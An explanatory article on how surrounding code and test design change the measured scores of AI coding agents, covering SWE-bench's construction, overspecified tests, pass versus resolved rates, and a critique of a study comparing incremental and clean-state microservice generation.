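# How surrounding code changes the measured ability of AI coding agents: adding to an existing system and building from requirements alone

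## How coding agents are tested, and what surrounding context contains

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands until it has something to submit. Developers use such agents to fix bugs, add features and write whole programs. Researchers measure them mostly by running tests on the code they produce. The scores depend a good deal on what code was there when the agent started, so the same agent can score quite differently when adding a part to a working system than when building from a written specification in an empty directory. The difference partly reflects ability, since existing code can help or hinder an agent. Grading also contributes, because a test written for one implementation can fail another that works just as well.

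### From request to submitted code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness, the program that runs the model, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns no more tool calls. The main output is usually the set of files the agent has changed on disk, and the final message only describes those changes.

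Research harnesses can be even simpler. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used mini-swe-agent for its software tasks. In this harness, the model issues one command at a time to Bash, the standard Linux command line, and at the end submits a patch, which is a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Other harnesses, such as the one in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), add dedicated commands for searching and editing, and an explicit submit command that ends the run. The mini-swe-agent prompt in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) instructs the agent to inspect the repository, reproduce the problem if possible, edit only the source files the task needs, run any visible checks, try edge cases and leave the tests unchanged.

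Surrounding context here means everything the agent can inspect besides the task description, whether or not it does. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a large project runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the agent has to choose what to open. It often doesn't open the relevant material. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) told agents where to find each project's contribution rules and explicitly instructed them to look there first, but the agents looked in only 28.9% of runs.

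### SWE-bench, the standard design

Most current tests of coding agents are modelled on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) or were designed in response to it. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code in repositories. Users of a project file issues there (bug reports or feature requests), and developers answer with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every case that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks.

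For each task, the agent receives the repository as it stood just before the human fix, along with the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. It doesn't see the fix or the tests that came with it. After the agent submits its patch, the grader restores the old repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test files. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they serve as regression tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the agent gets credit only if every test of both kinds passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure.

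One of the paper's examples shows the design working as intended. An issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, reported that a heading was formatted wrongly when a particular setting was on. An early model found the right function, but its edit made the function behave as if the setting were always on, so a test that runs with the setting off failed.

If the human fix introduced a function with a new name and the tests call that function, a solution that solves the problem under a different name fails. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove such tasks by searching the test logs for the errors that a missing name produces, but some remained. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flawed tests in that set too.

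Scores have risen sharply since 2023. That year, the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks when given a selection of files and no tools. In 2024, the first agent built for the benchmark reached 12.47%, according to SWE-bench. In October 2026, Dang and colleagues recorded rates between about 75% and 94% for four models on 500 tasks adapted from the Verified set.

Part of that rise may come from contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam questions in advance, which improves their results even if they don't memorise the answers. Its researchers probed models from three companies, and each could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Contamination also complicates comparisons of the two settings, because a model that saw a project in training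 may draw on that project's code even when it starts from an empty directory.

### Kinds of test

An interface is the set of names, paths, parameters and return values through which other code uses a piece of software. Tests differ mainly in which interfaces they use.

A unit test calls one component directly, typically a single function or class. Developers like unit tests because they run fast, give the same result every time and make the cause of a failure easy to find, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 12. Unit Testing*, from Google's book on software engineering. However, unit tests often depend on internal names and structure. An integration test checks whether several components work together through their interfaces. For example, it might send a payment request to one service and then check the new balance in another. A behavioural test checks only what is visible from outside, such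 as the output a program prints for a given input, so it works on any implementation.

These categories overlap. A unit test of a function that outside users already call is fairly portable, because any replacement would have to offer the same function, while a unit test of a helper class used only inside the component isn't portable at all. Trenk (2015), in *Testing on the Toilet*, a series of short notes for Google's engineers, distinguished public interfaces from "implementation-detail" classes and recommended testing the public interfaces. For grading an agent's code, whether a test targets a public interface probably matters more than what type of test it is called.

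Unit tests frequently rely on mocks, which *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) describes as objects "that mimic real objects for testing". A test of a payment service may replace the database with a mock that returns a fixed answer, so that no database has to run. A test can also use mocks to verify that the component made the expected calls to its neighbours, rather than checking the state of the system afterwards. *Test state, not interactions* takes this distinction from the same Google book. Either way, the test has to name what it replaces. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (Adnan, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on agents that used a train-booking system. In that system, the unit test for payments mocks two storage classes, `PaymentRepository` and `AddMoneyRepository`, and will not compile unless both exist under those names.

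### Pass rate and resolved rate

Benchmarks summarise test results in two ways. The pass rate is the share of individual tests that pass. The resolved rate is the share of tasks on which every required test passes, and it is the figure on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Suppose two agents attempt four tasks with ten tests each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Pass rate | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
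| Agent A | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 90% | 0% |
| Agent B | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 50% | 50% |

Agent A looks far better on the first measure and useless on the second. Which measure is fairer depends on why A keeps failing one test. If each failure is a real bug, a user would have four programs that don't quite work, but A may have solved every task if the failed tests require a name missing from the task description.

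An agent resolves a task only if it passes every test, so long lists of tests widen the gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks resolved. If an agent's code had a 95% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of ten tests about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and all of fifty tests about 8% of the time. In practice, failures cluster because one missing file can fail a whole batch of tests, so the drop is less steep, but it can still be large. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of larger programming tasks, tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, in the OpenHands harness. On average, it passed 45.53% of the tests for the new feature, and it resolved 10.5% of the tasks.

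The pass rate also depends on which tests are counted and how they are averaged. If all 90 tests pass on one task and all 10 fail on another, pooling the tests gives 90%, while averaging the two tasks gives 50%. Regression tests distort the figure even more. On a SWE-bench task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 tests, or 98%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by averaging over tasks and counting only fail-to-pass tests. A pass rate from one study is not comparable to a resolved rate from another, and even two pass rates may not be comparable.

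### The two settings

In incremental integration, the agent adds or restores a part of a system when the rest is already there. SWE-bench broadly fits this category, although most of its tasks are repairs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that roughly 18 to 22% of its tasks are feature requests. In generation from requirements alone, the agent builds software from a written specification, with no existing implementation to read.

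FeatureBench tests agents both on adding to an existing codebase and on building from scratch. To make an incremental task, its software runs a project's tests, records which functions each test reaches, and removes one feature's functions, except those that other features need. It then checks that the feature's tests now fail and that the sampled regression tests still pass. The agent must then restore the feature. In the harder version, the agent must build the same functionality from scratch. Even then, the prompt gives the import path and the exact inputs and outputs of the functions to write, because the tests call those functions by name and would fail a reasonable solution that used other names.

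"Requirements alone" can therefore mean anything from a prose description, which leaves every internal decision to the agent, to a specification that fixes the interface down to the parameter names. Such a specification already gives the agent part of what existing code would have supplied.

### What surrounding context supplies

Existing code can inform an agent by showing it something it would otherwise have to guess, and constrain it by ruling out solutions that would be acceptable elsewhere. Most kinds of context do both, in different proportions.

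| Context | How it informs | How it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Callers (code that uses the missing part) | They show the names, the arguments and the use of the results | The new code must accept those calls as they stand |
| Interfaces of neighbouring parts | They show which services and data types are available | The new code must call them correctly |
| Configuration | It shows the language version, libraries and addresses in use | The new code must build and run under those settings |
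| Conventions | Similar code offers a pattern to copy | Written rules exclude some working solutions |
| Descriptive documentation | It explains purpose and layout | Hardly at all, unless it states rules |
| Visible tests | They give worked examples of correct use | They fix exact results, and sometimes internal names |
| Hidden tests | Not at all | Just as much as visible tests |

The agent's code must pass hidden tests that the agent can't inspect, so these tests are not really context. They still belong in the comparison because an agent working in an existing system may be able to infer their requirements from callers and older tests, while an agent starting in an empty directory has only the specification.

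More information does not always help coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied files that developers add to a repository to brief coding agents. The agents followed the instructions in these files, but the rate of solved tasks did not change significantly, and costs rose by over 20% on average. General overviews of the repository did not help. In the original SWE-bench experiments, raising the limit on retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) lowered the success rate of Claude 2, the best model tested, from 1.96% to 1.22%. Those models are long obsolete and had no tools, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that irrelevant code can reduce a model's success rate.

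Conventions are the constraint that ordinary grading is most likely to miss. An agent faces them when it adds to an existing project but not when it starts from an empty directory. For example, the web framework Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each change, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. Nobody could derive either rule from general programming knowledge. Dang and colleagues turned 823 such rules from 12 projects into automatic checks and found that agents violated 43.1% of those that applied, even where their patches passed the functional tests.

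The two settings are hard to compare because moving from one to the other usually changes the task, the information and the tests together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProjDevBench*, gave agents some projects with a partial codebase and others with only a specification. Codex with the model GPT-5 scored 79.24 out of 100 on execution in the first group and 69.22 in the second, but the groups contain different problems, so the ten-point difference could come from the missing code or from harder projects. Adnan and colleagues kept the same target components in both settings, but they changed the grading from unit tests to integration tests, and their agents could read the tests only when the rest of the system was present. As Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a higher score can come from an easier test rather than a better system, so when the tests also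 change, the score alone can't show which happened.

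## Why correct code can fail tests written for another implementation

A specification describes what a program should do but leaves most implementation details open, so many different programs can satisfy it. Benchmark tests are usually written for one of them, the reference implementation, which is the original human-written code behind the task. Its author chose names, file locations, error messages and how to divide the code into classes, then wrote tests for the result. Some of those tests depend on these choices as well as on the specification. A test is overspecified if it checks for a detail that the task neither states nor lets a careful developer infer. Such a test can fail a program that does everything the task required.

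Suppose two developers each write a function that removes duplicates from a list of names. One keeps the names in their original order and the other sorts them alphabetically. If the request didn't mention order, both functions are correct. But the first developer's test probably compares the output with a list in the original order, because that is what the first function returned, so the second developer's function would fail it.

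The before-and-after check that SWE-bench's builders ran on their tests doesn't catch overspecified tests, because they also fail on the old code and pass on the reference implementation. Only a second correct implementation would expose them, and the standard procedure doesn't include one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces overly strict tests to pull requests, where developers write tests to validate a specific change and have no reason to allow for every other solution.

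*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much can be missed when tests are checked only against the starting code and a single reference implementation. Coding agents wrote tests for 300 tasks, and the researchers ran them on ten implementations of each task, five valid (including the reference) and five invalid. With the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the tests failed on the starting code and passed on the reference in 59.67% of tasks. In only 28.00% of tasks, they also passed on the other four valid implementations and failed on all five invalid ones. These figures don't carry over to tests by human developers, but checking those tests against a single reference can miss the same kinds of errors.

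Behavioural tests that check only returned values avoid part of the problem, because they can't distinguish two programs with the same input-output behaviour. A formal result in *Skeleton Coding* (2026) relies on this fact. These tests can still require more than the specification does, but only where the specification leaves the output open, like the order of the names above. However, they can't enforce legitimate requirements on structure, such as code that other developers can maintain.

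### The Train-Ticket payment service

The train-booking system in the experiment by Adnan and colleagues is Train-Ticket, an open-source Java project with 41 services. In one condition, they removed the payment service and had Codex rebuild it from written requirements, without the old code. The original unit test imports `Money` and `Payment` from the package `com.trainticket.entity`. (A Java package is a named group of classes, and its name normally matches a folder path.) The test also imports two storage classes, `PaymentRepository` and `AddMoneyRepository`, which it mocks. Codex put its code in a package named `payment`. It wrote a `MoneyTransaction` class and a `MoneyTransactionRepository` to store the records, but no `Money` or `AddMoneyRepository`.

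Java code has to compile before it can run. The test imports classes that the compiler can't find, so the build fails without producing a runnable test. The payment code never executes, so the outcome would have been the same whether or not Codex's payment logic was correct.

Renaming the classes might not be enough to make the test pass, because its mocks only work if the service calls the methods the test's author expected. Judging by the class names, the original service kept payments in one store and money added in another. If Codex's version gets a balance with one query to a single store, the mocks won't return the result it needs, so the test can compile and still fail.

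A Go re-implementation of the same payment service, listed on the documentation site pkg.go.dev, is also structured differently. Its `payment` package has types including `Money` and `Payment` but no `AddMoneyRepository`, though callers can still add money. A Java test couldn't run on Go code anyway, but the comparison suggests that `AddMoneyRepository` was one author's design choice and that a payment service can work without it.

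Adnan and colleagues describe Codex's payment code as functionally correct. The failed compilation is not evidence for or against that. One way to check is to send the generated service and the original the same requests (make a payment, add money, look up the records), including some that should fail, and compare the replies and stored data. Another is to point the unit test's imports and mocks at Codex's classes and leave the expected results unchanged. The researchers instead ran the tests of other services that use the generated one. Those tests are good evidence if they send requests to the new code, but the researchers had deleted the other services' calls to the removed service before generation, and the paper doesn't mention restoring them.

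### What tests can require beyond the task

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose deciding whether a test is at fault by imagining competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. If any correct, reasonable fix they might write would fail the test, the test is overspecified. To apply this criterion, Aggarwal and Hu have language models list everything the tests require and mark each item as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open.

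Items that only existing code settles are open for an agent in an empty directory, so the same test can be fair in one setting and overspecified in the other. How much the surrounding code helps depends on the kind of detail:

| What the test depends on | Example | Can surrounding code supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Package and file paths | `com.trainticket.entity` | Usually, since neighbouring code and build files show the layout |
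| Class and function names | `get_annotation` in pylint | Only if callers, documentation or older tests already use the name |
| Constructor and function signatures | The `edit_only` parameter in Django | Yes for existing components, rarely for a new parameter |
| Mocked internals | `AddMoneyRepository` | Sometimes, if similar components share the design |
| Exact messages | The precise wording of an error | Partly, since similar messages show the style |
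| Unstated return values | `"0-0-0"` for an invalid date | Sometimes, but existing behaviour can suggest a different value |

One example from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified involves pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Users wanted its diagram generator to read type hints. The human fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a solution has no function with that name, the import fails when the test runner loads the file and none of the file's tests run, much as a missing name in Java would stop the tests from compiling. An agent couldn't have found the name in the old repository because the function didn't exist yet.

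Constructors, the routines that create objects, are easier to get right in an existing system, because an agent can see how other code calls them. *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, a 2025 study, shows how a change can break those calls. It examined Sorald, a Java repair tool that doesn't use an AI agent. Sorald gave some classes private constructors, which outside code can't call, and every test that created objects of those classes failed. Of 1,962 failing tests, 1,694 stopped at an access error. Such a failure matters to users only if code besides the tests creates those objects.

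Following the surrounding code can even cause a correct fix to fail. In one Django task, a date-selection widget crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash, but the test requires the widget to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns the values the user submitted. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a developer who follows that precedent fixes the crash but fails the test.

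In another Django example, a login form had stopped limiting the length of usernames in its HTML. The test checks that the program stores the limit as the integer 255. A patch that stores it as the text `'255'`, as Django's own character field does, produces identical HTML but fails the test. When a language model rewrote the test to check the HTML instead, 22 of 23 previously failing patches passed. This is strong evidence that the original test was bad, because the issue was about the HTML. But a patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks.

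When a specification leaves a requirement open, an agent can still meet it by guessing, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training. OpenAI found an example of recall in a Django task whose tests need a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model may have succeeded more because of contamination than skill, and an equally capable model that wasn't trained on the release notes could fail.

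Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw the specification and the tests but not the repository, so they could count a detail as open when existing code settles it. OpenAI gave its reviewing agents the repository because nearby code and conventions often resolve what looks like ambiguity in the task description.

### Required names and arbitrary names

Software components refer to each other by name, so a mismatch is often a real fault. If existing code calls `calculate_total` and the agent writes `compute_total`, the program breaks when someone uses that feature. One way to tell whether a mismatch is a real fault is to ask whether anything would still fail if the tests were deleted. If other code, configuration or outside users depend on the name, it is required, and getting it wrong is an integration failure. If only the tests depend on it, the name was an arbitrary choice by the reference author,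 and the mismatch does no harm.

Train-Ticket's services communicate through web requests, so the payment service must accept requests at a specific address and use specific field names in its messages. The name `AddMoneyRepository` is arbitrary because it is internal to the payment service and other services can't access it.

Even names that no outside code uses must be consistent within the code. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole classes, describes a generated class that crashes because it stores a session identifier as `_session_id` and later reads `session_id`. Either name would have worked if the model had used it throughout. The paper also describes a solution that failed because it raised a `ValueError` where the original interface specified different behaviour. An error type can be as binding as a function name, because code written to handle one type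 of error generally won't catch another.

A compilation error alone doesn't show whether the agent had been given the missing name. In the *FeatureArc* benchmark (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents extend a feature over several stages, and at each stage they receive a contract with the names, signatures, constants and error messages they need. Across all agents, 1,304 stages failed the tests for new behaviour, and in 236 of these the tests didn't compile, as in the Train-Ticket case. *FeatureArc* attributes 228 of the 236 to the agent, and 61.4% of the 228 to interface mismatches such as missing names or wrong parameter types. But 44.1% of the missing names appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one. The agents had therefore been given about three quarters of the missing names, and it is fair to fail them for not using those.

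Wang and colleagues also examined 60 stages in which the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34, the specifications explicitly stated the first expectation that the code missed. In another 12, it could be inferred from the specifications. In the remaining 14, it could be inferred from the starting repository, so an agent with only the specifications would have had to guess it. All 60 expectations were therefore supported by the specifications or the repository, but the researchers had already removed tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour.

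Whether software needs a particular name to work is separate from whether the agent could have known that name. Suppose the written requirements omit the web address that other services use for payments. An agent working from those requirements alone may choose a different address, and its service will fail on integration. A test that rejects the service is correct, but the failure is weak evidence about the agent's skill. By contrast, when Adnan and colleagues' agents worked in an existing system, they could read its unit tests, so they could see the name `AddMoneyRepository` and use it. An agent that used a different name would have overlooked useful information, yet its payment service might still work.

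### How wrong verdicts change a score

Tests make two kinds of error. A false rejection fails correct code, and a false acceptance passes incorrect code. Let *c* be the share of an agent's submissions that are correct, *r* the share of correct submissions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of incorrect submissions that they accept. The measured score *p* is then

p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

The first term counts correct submissions that pass, and the second counts incorrect submissions that pass. The formula applies to whole submissions, so it describes a resolved rate, not a pass rate.

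The following numbers are invented. The same agent, with 80% of its submissions correct, faces two sets of tests:

| | Tests tied to internal structure | Tests that check little |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions (c) | 80% | 80% |
| False rejection rate (r) | 25% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate (a) | 5% | 60% |
| Correct submissions that pass | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% | 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% |
| Incorrect submissions that pass | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% |
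| Measured score (p) | 61% | about 90% |

The scores differ by 29 points although the agent's ability is the same. About 18 of those points come from fewer false rejections and 11 from more false acceptances. The first score is too low and the second too high, so neither can be taken as the true score.

The second set of tests gives the higher score but is worse at distinguishing between agents. When *c* rises by one point, *p* rises by 1 − r − a points, which is 0.70 with the first set and 0.38 with the second. An agent that improved from 80% to 90% correct would therefore gain 7 points on the first set and 3.8 on the second. Comparing agents scored on different tests can also rank them in the wrong order. An agent with 90% correct submissions would score 68% on the first set, while one with 60% correct would score 83% on the second.

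If researchers knew how often the tests reject correct code (r) and accept incorrect code (a), they could calculate the true share of correct solutions (c) from the pass rate (p) as c = (p − a)/(1 − r − a), provided that r + a is below 1. In practice, they rarely know either error rate. Both rates depend on the agent as well as the tests, because an agent will have fewer correct solutions rejected if its coding habits match the reference author's or its model saw the reference code in training.

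The false rejection rate *r* can be lower than the share of tasks with a flawed test, because some correct solutions still pass a flawed test. Suppose 30 of 100 equally difficult tasks have an overspecified test, but two thirds of the correct solutions to those tasks happen to meet the extra requirement. Then *r* is 10%. In four tasks that human reviewers had approved, both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges identified a choice that the tests require but the specification leaves open, such as the order of a de-duplicated list. Nearly all the top agents passed those tasks anyway.

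Researchers sometimes confuse the share of tasks with faulty tests with the share of valid patches that tests reject. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified to catch more wrong patches. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests in 53 of them encoded behaviour specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests and reported a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure counts tasks with problematic tests, not valid patches that the tests rejected. The case also shows that strengthening tests to catch wrong patches can make them reject valid ones, because each added check may require something arbitrary.

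Measuring directly how often tests reject incorrect code and accept correct code requires running them on many solutions. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agent-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches on average, the highest rate of any agent, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. The study counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so its figures measure agreement with those tests and can't show how often the official tests are wrong.

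False rejections, where a test fails correct code, are harder to prove than false acceptances, where it passes wrong code. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may actually be wrong. Someone has to establish by other means that it is correct, which usually involves judging it against an informally worded request. Benchmark builders can avoid some of this work by preparing programs they already know to be correct or faulty. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes running each selected test suite on alternative programs that satisfy the written contract, which should pass, and on programs with planted faults, which should fail.

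## An experiment that compared the two settings

Adnan and colleagues had the same agents rebuild the same microservices in both settings. Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner's *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices* describes a microservice system as an application made up of small, independent services. Each service handles one business task, such as payments. It runs in its own process and exchanges messages with the others. Microservices suit this experiment because a researcher can remove one, have an agent write a replacement and check whether the rest of the application still works.

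Agents passed 47 to 76% of tests on average when they worked inside the existing system, and 81 to 98% when they started from written requirements. The researchers graded the two settings with different tests, so the surrounding code may not explain the whole difference.

### Design

The study used four Java projects. PiggyMetrics and Train-Ticket are popular open-source systems, while TeamSync and Project-Management are private student projects. From each project, the researchers chose three services that mattered most to its business logic. Three agents rebuilt them: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Code Qwen. Each agent rebuilt all 12 services once under every combination of two settings and two prompts, producing 144 services in total.

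| | Incremental setting | Clean-state setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted before generation | The service's own code | The service's own code and the other services' calls to it |
| What the agent started from | The rest of the system | Written requirements |
| The service's original unit tests | The agent could read them | The agent could not read them |
| Tests used for grading | Those same unit tests | Tests of other services that use the generated one |

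The first prompt was minimal and left the agent to find out what it needed. For the second, the researchers had Claude Code summarize how the original service worked and added that summary. In the clean-state setting, the summary gave the agent information from the code that the researchers had deleted, so only the runs with the minimal prompt came close to generation from requirements alone.

### Scores by agent and project

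The table gives the percentage of tests passed. "Minimal" and "summary" refer to the two prompts.

| Agent | Project | Incremental, minimal | Incremental, summary | Clean state, minimal | Clean state, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | PiggyMetrics | 91.1 | 81.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| | Train-Ticket | 92.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| | TeamSync | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Project-Management | 44.3 | 43.9 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
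| | **Average** | **73.7** | **63.2** | **96.9** | **97.8** |
| Codex | PiggyMetrics | 93.8 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 65.7 |
| | Train-Ticket | 100.0 | 59.8 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| | TeamSync | 66.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Project-Management | 43.0 | 48.0 | 96.3 | 63.0 |
| | **Average** | **75.9** | **50.3** | **98.1** | **81.4** |
| Code Qwen | PiggyMetrics | 66.7 | 84.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| | Train-Ticket | 60.6 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 97.0 |
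| | TeamSync | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Project-Management | 41.5 | 46.0 | 96.3 | 63.0 |
| | **Average** | **50.5** | **47.2** | **81.9** | **89.5** |

The researchers also scored the original human-written code as a baseline. It passed every unit test on three projects and 92.3% on Project-Management. On the clean-state tests, it scored 100% on PiggyMetrics and TeamSync, 92.3% on Project-Management and 81.5% on Train-Ticket.

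The paper's summary figures differ slightly from those in its table. According to its conclusion, 65% of services were functionally correct in the incremental setting and 95% in the clean-state setting. Averaging the six agent means for each setting gives about 60% and 91%. Using only each agent's better prompt gives 67% and 95%, which matches only the clean-state figure. The conclusion also presents a pass rate as a share of correct services.

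The table implies a gap of about 31 percentage points, but elsewhere the paper gives it as 34. The 34 may be a difference in ranks, because it comes from a Dunn test, which ranks all the scores and compares the two groups' average ranks. With 72 services in each group, the reported test statistic (Z = 5.180) corresponds to a difference of about 36 ranks, or slightly fewer if many services tied, as they probably did at 100%.

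The difference between the settings is highly significant by the paper's tests (p < 0.001), but that probably overstates the certainty. The 144 services are versions of only 12 originals, so they are not independent observations. Each combination was also attempted only once, so we can't tell how much an agent's score varies from run to run. I expect the gap to survive a more careful analysis because it is so large, but a significance test can't show what caused it.

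Claude Code and Codex wrote code that was 20 to 30% less complex than the human originals on two standard measures, one of how many branches a program has and the other of how hard it is to follow. Simpler code is usually easier to maintain, but it can be simpler because something is missing. Generating a service took an average of 7.6 to 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $2.98 to $13.28, depending on the agent.

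### Why a summary might lower the score

With the summary added, Codex's incremental average fell from 75.9% to 50.3% and Claude Code's from 73.7% to 63.2%. Code Qwen's fell by only about three points. It seems odd that describing the original service would make it harder to rebuild. Adnan and colleagues explain this with a case from PiggyMetrics.

The notification service in PiggyMetrics stores its data in a MongoDB database. One of its data types, `Frequency`, needs converters, which are short pieces of code that translate between the Java value and its stored form. With the minimal prompt, Codex explored the repository, worked out that the converters were necessary and passed all the tests. With the summary, it wrote a configuration without them, and 12 of the 18 tests failed.

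The summary mentioned the converters only briefly, in its implementation notes, and gave much more prominence to login security, scheduled tasks and communication between services. The researchers conclude that the agent anchored on the prominent features and explored less. Runs with the summary also used fewer input tokens, as one would expect if agents were opening fewer files.

This is a plausible account of one failure, but it can't explain Codex's lower average. Codex's overall score on PiggyMetrics barely moved, from 93.8% to 93.3%. The 93.3% is hard to reconcile with that failure, because if the three services count equally, one service at 33.3% limits the project to 77.8%. Nearly all of Codex's decline came from TeamSync, where it dropped from 66.7% to zero, and Train-Ticket, where it dropped from 100% to 59.8%.

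The Train-Ticket results are the better evidence that summaries can hurt performance, because all three agents lost between 32 and 40 points on that project. The summary sometimes helped on the other projects. For example, Code Qwen gained 17 points on PiggyMetrics.

Across both settings, the difference between the prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.140). If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 14% of the time. But the summary lowered the average by about 13 points in the incremental setting and by about 3 in the clean state, so combining the settings could hide a real effect confined to the incremental one.

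Other experiments with written guidance give little reason to expect a large drop. Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files written by a language model lowered the solve rate by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on another, but neither drop was significant. Their agents also took more steps with the files, which doesn't fit the idea that a written overview makes agents explore less. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Codex and Claude Code with and without a repository's guidance file. Codex passed 56.9% of runs with the full file and 58.8% without it, while Claude Code passed 55.6% with it and 53.3% without it.

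These files describe a whole repository, though, while the summaries used by Adnan and colleagues described the exact component the agent had to write. An agent has more reason to stop looking when it believes it already has the design. Khatri's experiment was also small, and the paper estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 points.

### What the clean-state tests could detect

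Adnan and colleagues had a good reason not to use the original unit tests in the clean-state setting, since those tests require internal names that the agent couldn't have known, as in the payment example. But this doesn't make the two settings comparable. The researchers list the change of tests as a threat to the study's validity, because the two kinds of test check different aspects of correctness, and they attribute the high clean-state scores partly to the flexibility of integration tests. Yet in the abstract they present the same scores as a sign that agents adhere strongly to API contracts, the agreed form of the requests and replies between services.

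The scores support that claim only if the tests sent requests to the generated services. There are two reasons to doubt that they always did.

First, the researchers may never have restored the calls they deleted. Without them, the other services could not reach the new one, so their tests could pass no matter what it did.

Second, a neighbouring service's test can replace the real payment service with a mock. Gregor and colleagues knew of no extensive, human-written integration tests publicly available for Train-Ticket, so they had student teams write some and built a suite of 210 tests largely from that work. The project's own tests may therefore exercise few real connections between services.

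The Train-Ticket scores look suspicious. The original code passed 81.5% of the clean-state tests, while five of the six combinations of agent and prompt passed 97.0%. A shared cause outside the generated code seems more likely than three agents, working separately, improving the system by exactly the same amount. For example, deleting the calls might have removed whatever made the original fail. Some real improvement is still possible, since Gregor and colleagues found 51 faults in version 0.0.4 of Train-Ticket, of which 33 remained entirely unresolved in version 1.0.0.

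Train-Ticket also has an unusual convention that should have led some agents to make mistakes. Most of its services return the web status code 200, which normally means success, even when a request fails, and report the failure in a separate field of the reply. A developer who had only a prose description of the payment service would probably return an ordinary error code, and any caller that relied on the field could then misread the reply. If the agents followed the convention, they may have learned it from the prompt or remembered the project from training. If they didn't follow it, the tests probably didn't check for it.

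The tests did detect some failures, and a service that didn't build or start probably lost marks. Codex's clean-state score on PiggyMetrics fell from 99.0% to 65.7% when it had the summary, and its score on Project-Management fell from 96.3% to 63.0%. Both drops are 33.3 points, as would happen if one of the three services had failed completely.

The researchers didn't score a stub, a dummy service that starts and accepts requests but returns only fixed or empty replies. A score of 97% would be impressive if a stub scored 20%, but it would be almost no evidence of the agent's ability if a stub scored 95%.

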